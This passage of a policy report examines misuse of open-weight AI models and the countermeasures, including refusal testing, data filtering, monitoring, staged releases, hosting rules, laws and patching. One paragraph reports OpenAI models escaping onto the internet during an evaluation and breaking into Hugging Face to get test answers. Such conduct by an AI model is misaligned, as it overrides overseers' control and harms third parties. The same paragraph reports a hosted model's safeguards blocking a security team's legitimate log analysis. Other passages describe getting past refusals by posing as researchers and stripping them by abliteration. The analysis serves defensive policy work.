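Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user expressed a wish to cause harm, and with 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Some of the additional answers would be appropriate for a real researcher, so the higher figure isn't purely a failure rate. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, as the hackers in earlier cases claimed to be security testers.

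In the pilot, Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, and the Chinese model MiniMax came close, so the results don't support a simple ranking of closed models above open ones. However, two open models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. A refusal test on an open model therefore mainly measures protection against people who use the model unmodified. The developer should also try to remove the refusals and publish the results.

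### Safeguards inside the weights

One way to make a safeguard last is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering material related to biological weapons out of the training text for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at the filtered subject even after further training on 300 million tokens about it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool.

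OpenAI had less success with a weaker form of data filtering. It trained gpt-oss with only about half the usual amount of some biology data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Half the data is probably enough for a model to learn the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the dangerous part completely. AISI's warning that fine-tuning might undo the filtering in protein models is another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

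Filtering training data suits narrow technical knowledge. It can't do much about fraud, since a model that has learned to write a polite email from a bank can also write a fake one. Sexual images are an intermediate case. Stability AI filtered them out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, but people could keep using the first version or train the new one on the missing material.

Researchers are also trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, so that an attacker who trains the model on dangerous material makes little progress. Wallace and colleagues list this among the methods that safe open releases will probably need. Until such methods work reliably, developers have to assume that a skilled user can undo the safeguards in a downloaded model.

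### Monitoring cheap hosted models

Google's shutdown of the accounts behind PROMPTSPY shows that a provider can catch misuse of even its cheapest model, but not how many other accounts Google missed or whether the people behind the malware opened new ones. Providers publish how many accounts they ban much more readily than what the banned users do next.

Monitoring adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model than a large one. If a provider checks every token with a separate 1-billion-parameter model, the check takes about 2 × 10^9 operations per token. Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, needs 6.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so the check adds about 3 percent to the computation. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it adds about 33 percent. Providers that compete on price therefore have a reason to check less, even though a cheap model may be good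 enough for a scammer.

Ready-made filters could reduce the development cost. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. Companies that host other developers' open models could add such a filter, but someone running a private copy can leave it out.

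Filtering also can't determine whether a user has permission to test a system, which is how attackers posing as security testers got past it. For hacking, a provider could ask high-volume users to prove who they are and which systems they may test. Legitimate testers would lose some time and privacy, and the checks wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a verified customer's key.

### The case for open weights

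Any restriction on open releases also affects lawful users. In July 2026, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that universities and small businesses can adapt an open model without paying frontier prices for every task, and that competition between many developers and hosts keeps prices down. Customers can also keep their data on their own computers and aren't tied to one supplier.

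These are substantial benefits, and a cheap open model saves a hospital as much as it saves a criminal. Open weights also make some safety research possible. O'Brien and colleagues could test tampering thoroughly because they had the models' weights. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model in the same way without the developer's help.

Many signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and others host or develop the models. But they concede the main safety objection, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose "premature restrictions" and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Fraud and sexual images are demonstrated harms, so this position is compatible with much stricter rules against both.

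Their argument about defence got a practical test that same month. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security team gave the attack logs to a hosted frontier model, but its safeguards blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the sensitive logs in-house, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*.

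The case shows that a refusal can hurt a defender when help is most needed. A hosted provider could address this by approving security teams in advance, so the case doesn't establish that everyone needs unrestricted access to the most capable models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as giving such approval for the models most capable of building exploits. Advance approval wouldn't have kept Hugging Face's logs on its own computers, though, and it favours organisations large enough to know they will need it.

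Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks advocates of open models overstate the benefit to defenders. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. This is a good argument about hospitals, which may lack the staff to use a new tool quickly, but it is weaker for organisations like Mozilla, whose fixes can protect every user of a browser at once.

### Releasing the weights in stages

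A developer can give defenders some of this benefit before attackers get the same model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

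Two weeks is short compared with the time most organisations take to repair their software. For an organisation that needs a year, it is about 4 percent of that time. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview lasted longer, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the programme. That count is the clearest measured result of any release control discussed here, but finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it, and nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the head start prevented.

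A longer delay would give defenders more time but hurt Z.ai's business more, since a rival can release a similar model in the meantime. Z.ai also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have the same tools as the companies Anthropic had chosen. A staged release could include many of them if the developer let them apply for early access. Staging would help little with scams or fake nudes, because defenders have nothing like a software patch to protect people from either.

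### Hosting sites and their rules

Most people download open models from a site such as Hugging Face rather than directly from the developer. These sites could refuse to host models made for crime. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, compared this policy with what was on the site in November. In early October, Hugging Face had removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". ("Abliterated" means someone has removed the part of the model that makes it refuse requests.) The same user still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted Kimi K3.1. Another uploader's GLM-5.3 also remained available, although its description said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity"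 and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and not the others.

A rule about what a model is "designed" for is easy to evade by changing the model's description. A rule against all uncensored models would be harder to evade but would also affect lawful users, including researchers and people who are tired of refusals. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that a model can contain illegal content and also be a tool with many uses. A moderator can look at a photo and decide whether it is allowed, but can't see everything a model might produce.

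Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser window without installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics investigated the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those (about 61 percent of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

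In a separate check, the researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to leading image-editing models on Spaces and asked for the same picture topless. Seven of nine complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The check didn't cover what people do with downloaded models, and popular image editors aren't typical of all Spaces. But the host can still filter requests on Spaces, so it may still be able to intervene after someone removes an open model's refusals.

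Enforcement on one site can also lead users to move models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment companies could evidently change Civitai's rules, but the models remained available.

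Hugging Face removed some sexual deepfake tools after journalists reported them in 2025. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still on the site, and most of the uploaders it had identified still seemed to have accounts. If Hugging Face removes an uploader's models but leaves the account open, the uploader can post more.

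No one has measured well how much crime such removals prevent. They probably deter casual users more than skilled ones, who can strip a model's refusals with a single command. For models of real people, the site could at least compare new uploads with files it has already removed. Exact copies are easy to detect, but a slight change to the file is enough to avoid a match. To limit displacement to other sites, the large sites would have to share their lists of removed files, as social media companies already do for known images of child sexual abuse.

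### Laws against nudify services and intimate images

A law can target a nudify service regardless of which model it uses or how large that model is. The EU and Britain have both moved to ban such services. Drafting the definition is hard because it must cover an app sold for undressing people but not every image editor that could do the same. The operators may also be anonymous or in another country.

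San Francisco's lawsuit shows that enforcement can reduce the number of nudify sites. In 2025, the city attorney's office said that ten of the sites in the suit were offline or no longer reachable from California. This doesn't show that abuse fell, since their customers may have gone elsewhere. Service providers can also affect whether a forum stays online, because it needs video storage and a network connection even if every model used to make the videos is free. Mr. Deepfakes, the large forum for fake sexual videos, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

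The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law applies regardless of how the image was made, so using a small or private model gives an offender no legal advantage.

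But a victim has to find the image before asking for its removal, and the duty doesn't help when classmates share a picture in a private chat. It would also have been of limited use in the Grok episode. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Many showed people in bikinis, and such images probably fall outside the act's definition of an intimate image. X later limited the feature to paying users, which worked much faster because it stopped images before anyone had to report them.

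The takedown duty will also lead cautious platforms to remove some lawful images. A platform can face penalties for leaving up an image it should have removed, but the act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. There doesn't yet seem to be a published estimate of how often platforms remove lawful images, or of how much the law has reduced abuse.

### Banks and phone companies

Most frauds involve a payment, which gives a bank a chance to stop them. The bank can check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, delay an unusual transfer, or freeze the receiving account. None of these steps depends on whether a person, a small model or a frontier model wrote the scam message.

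Since October 2024, Britain has gone further by requiring banks to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank holding the fraudster's account also has a reason to check its customers more closely.

The rule's effect on fraud is hard to separate from the effects of other things banks were doing. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, recorded 20 percent fewer of these cases in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2 percent. The rule applied for less than three months of that year. Reimbursement also moves a loss from the victim to the banks without necessarily preventing it. Some customers may take less care, and banks that want to avoid claims may block legitimate payments.

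The rule wouldn't cover a fraud like the one at Arup, a large company whose employee sent the money from Hong Kong. A cheaper control that might have helped there is to have staff call the manager back, on a number they already have, before making a large payment. A cloned voice on the first call won't help the criminal if the second call reaches the real manager. The check takes a few minutes per payment, but it works only if staff still do it when someone senior seems to be in a hurry.

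Phone companies can check where a call comes from. American carriers must use a system that authenticates caller ID, which makes it harder to fake a bank's or relative's number. The system verifies only the number, so it does nothing about a cloned voice on a genuine line or in a messaging app. US regulators also ruled in 2024 that existing restrictions on automated calls cover AI-generated voices. Nobody seems to have measured whether either step has reduced voice-clone fraud, and that would be hard to do while official figures don't count such fraud separately.

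### Faster patching

Fixing a software flaw protects people from every attacker who relies on it, including those with private models. Stokel-Walker describes Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. Those exploits would mostly fail against people who had already installed the fixes.

The most avoidable delay is in the Firefox case, where a fix was public before users could install it. If a developer publishes a fix 14 days before the update and a typical user takes 10 days to install the update, attackers have 24 days to study the fix. Publishing the fix and the update together would cut that to 10 days. Coordinating the two is harder for open-source projects, whose volunteers review each other's changes in public. A rushed update can also break other software.

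Finding more flaws helps only if people have time to fix them. After the wave of critical flaws in October 2026, Lambert cited reports that cyberattack responders were under strain, and expected the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being brought in. But with open models only four to seven months behind on AISI's tests, a vulnerability that waits a year for a fix may be within reach of a freely downloadable model well before the fix arrives.
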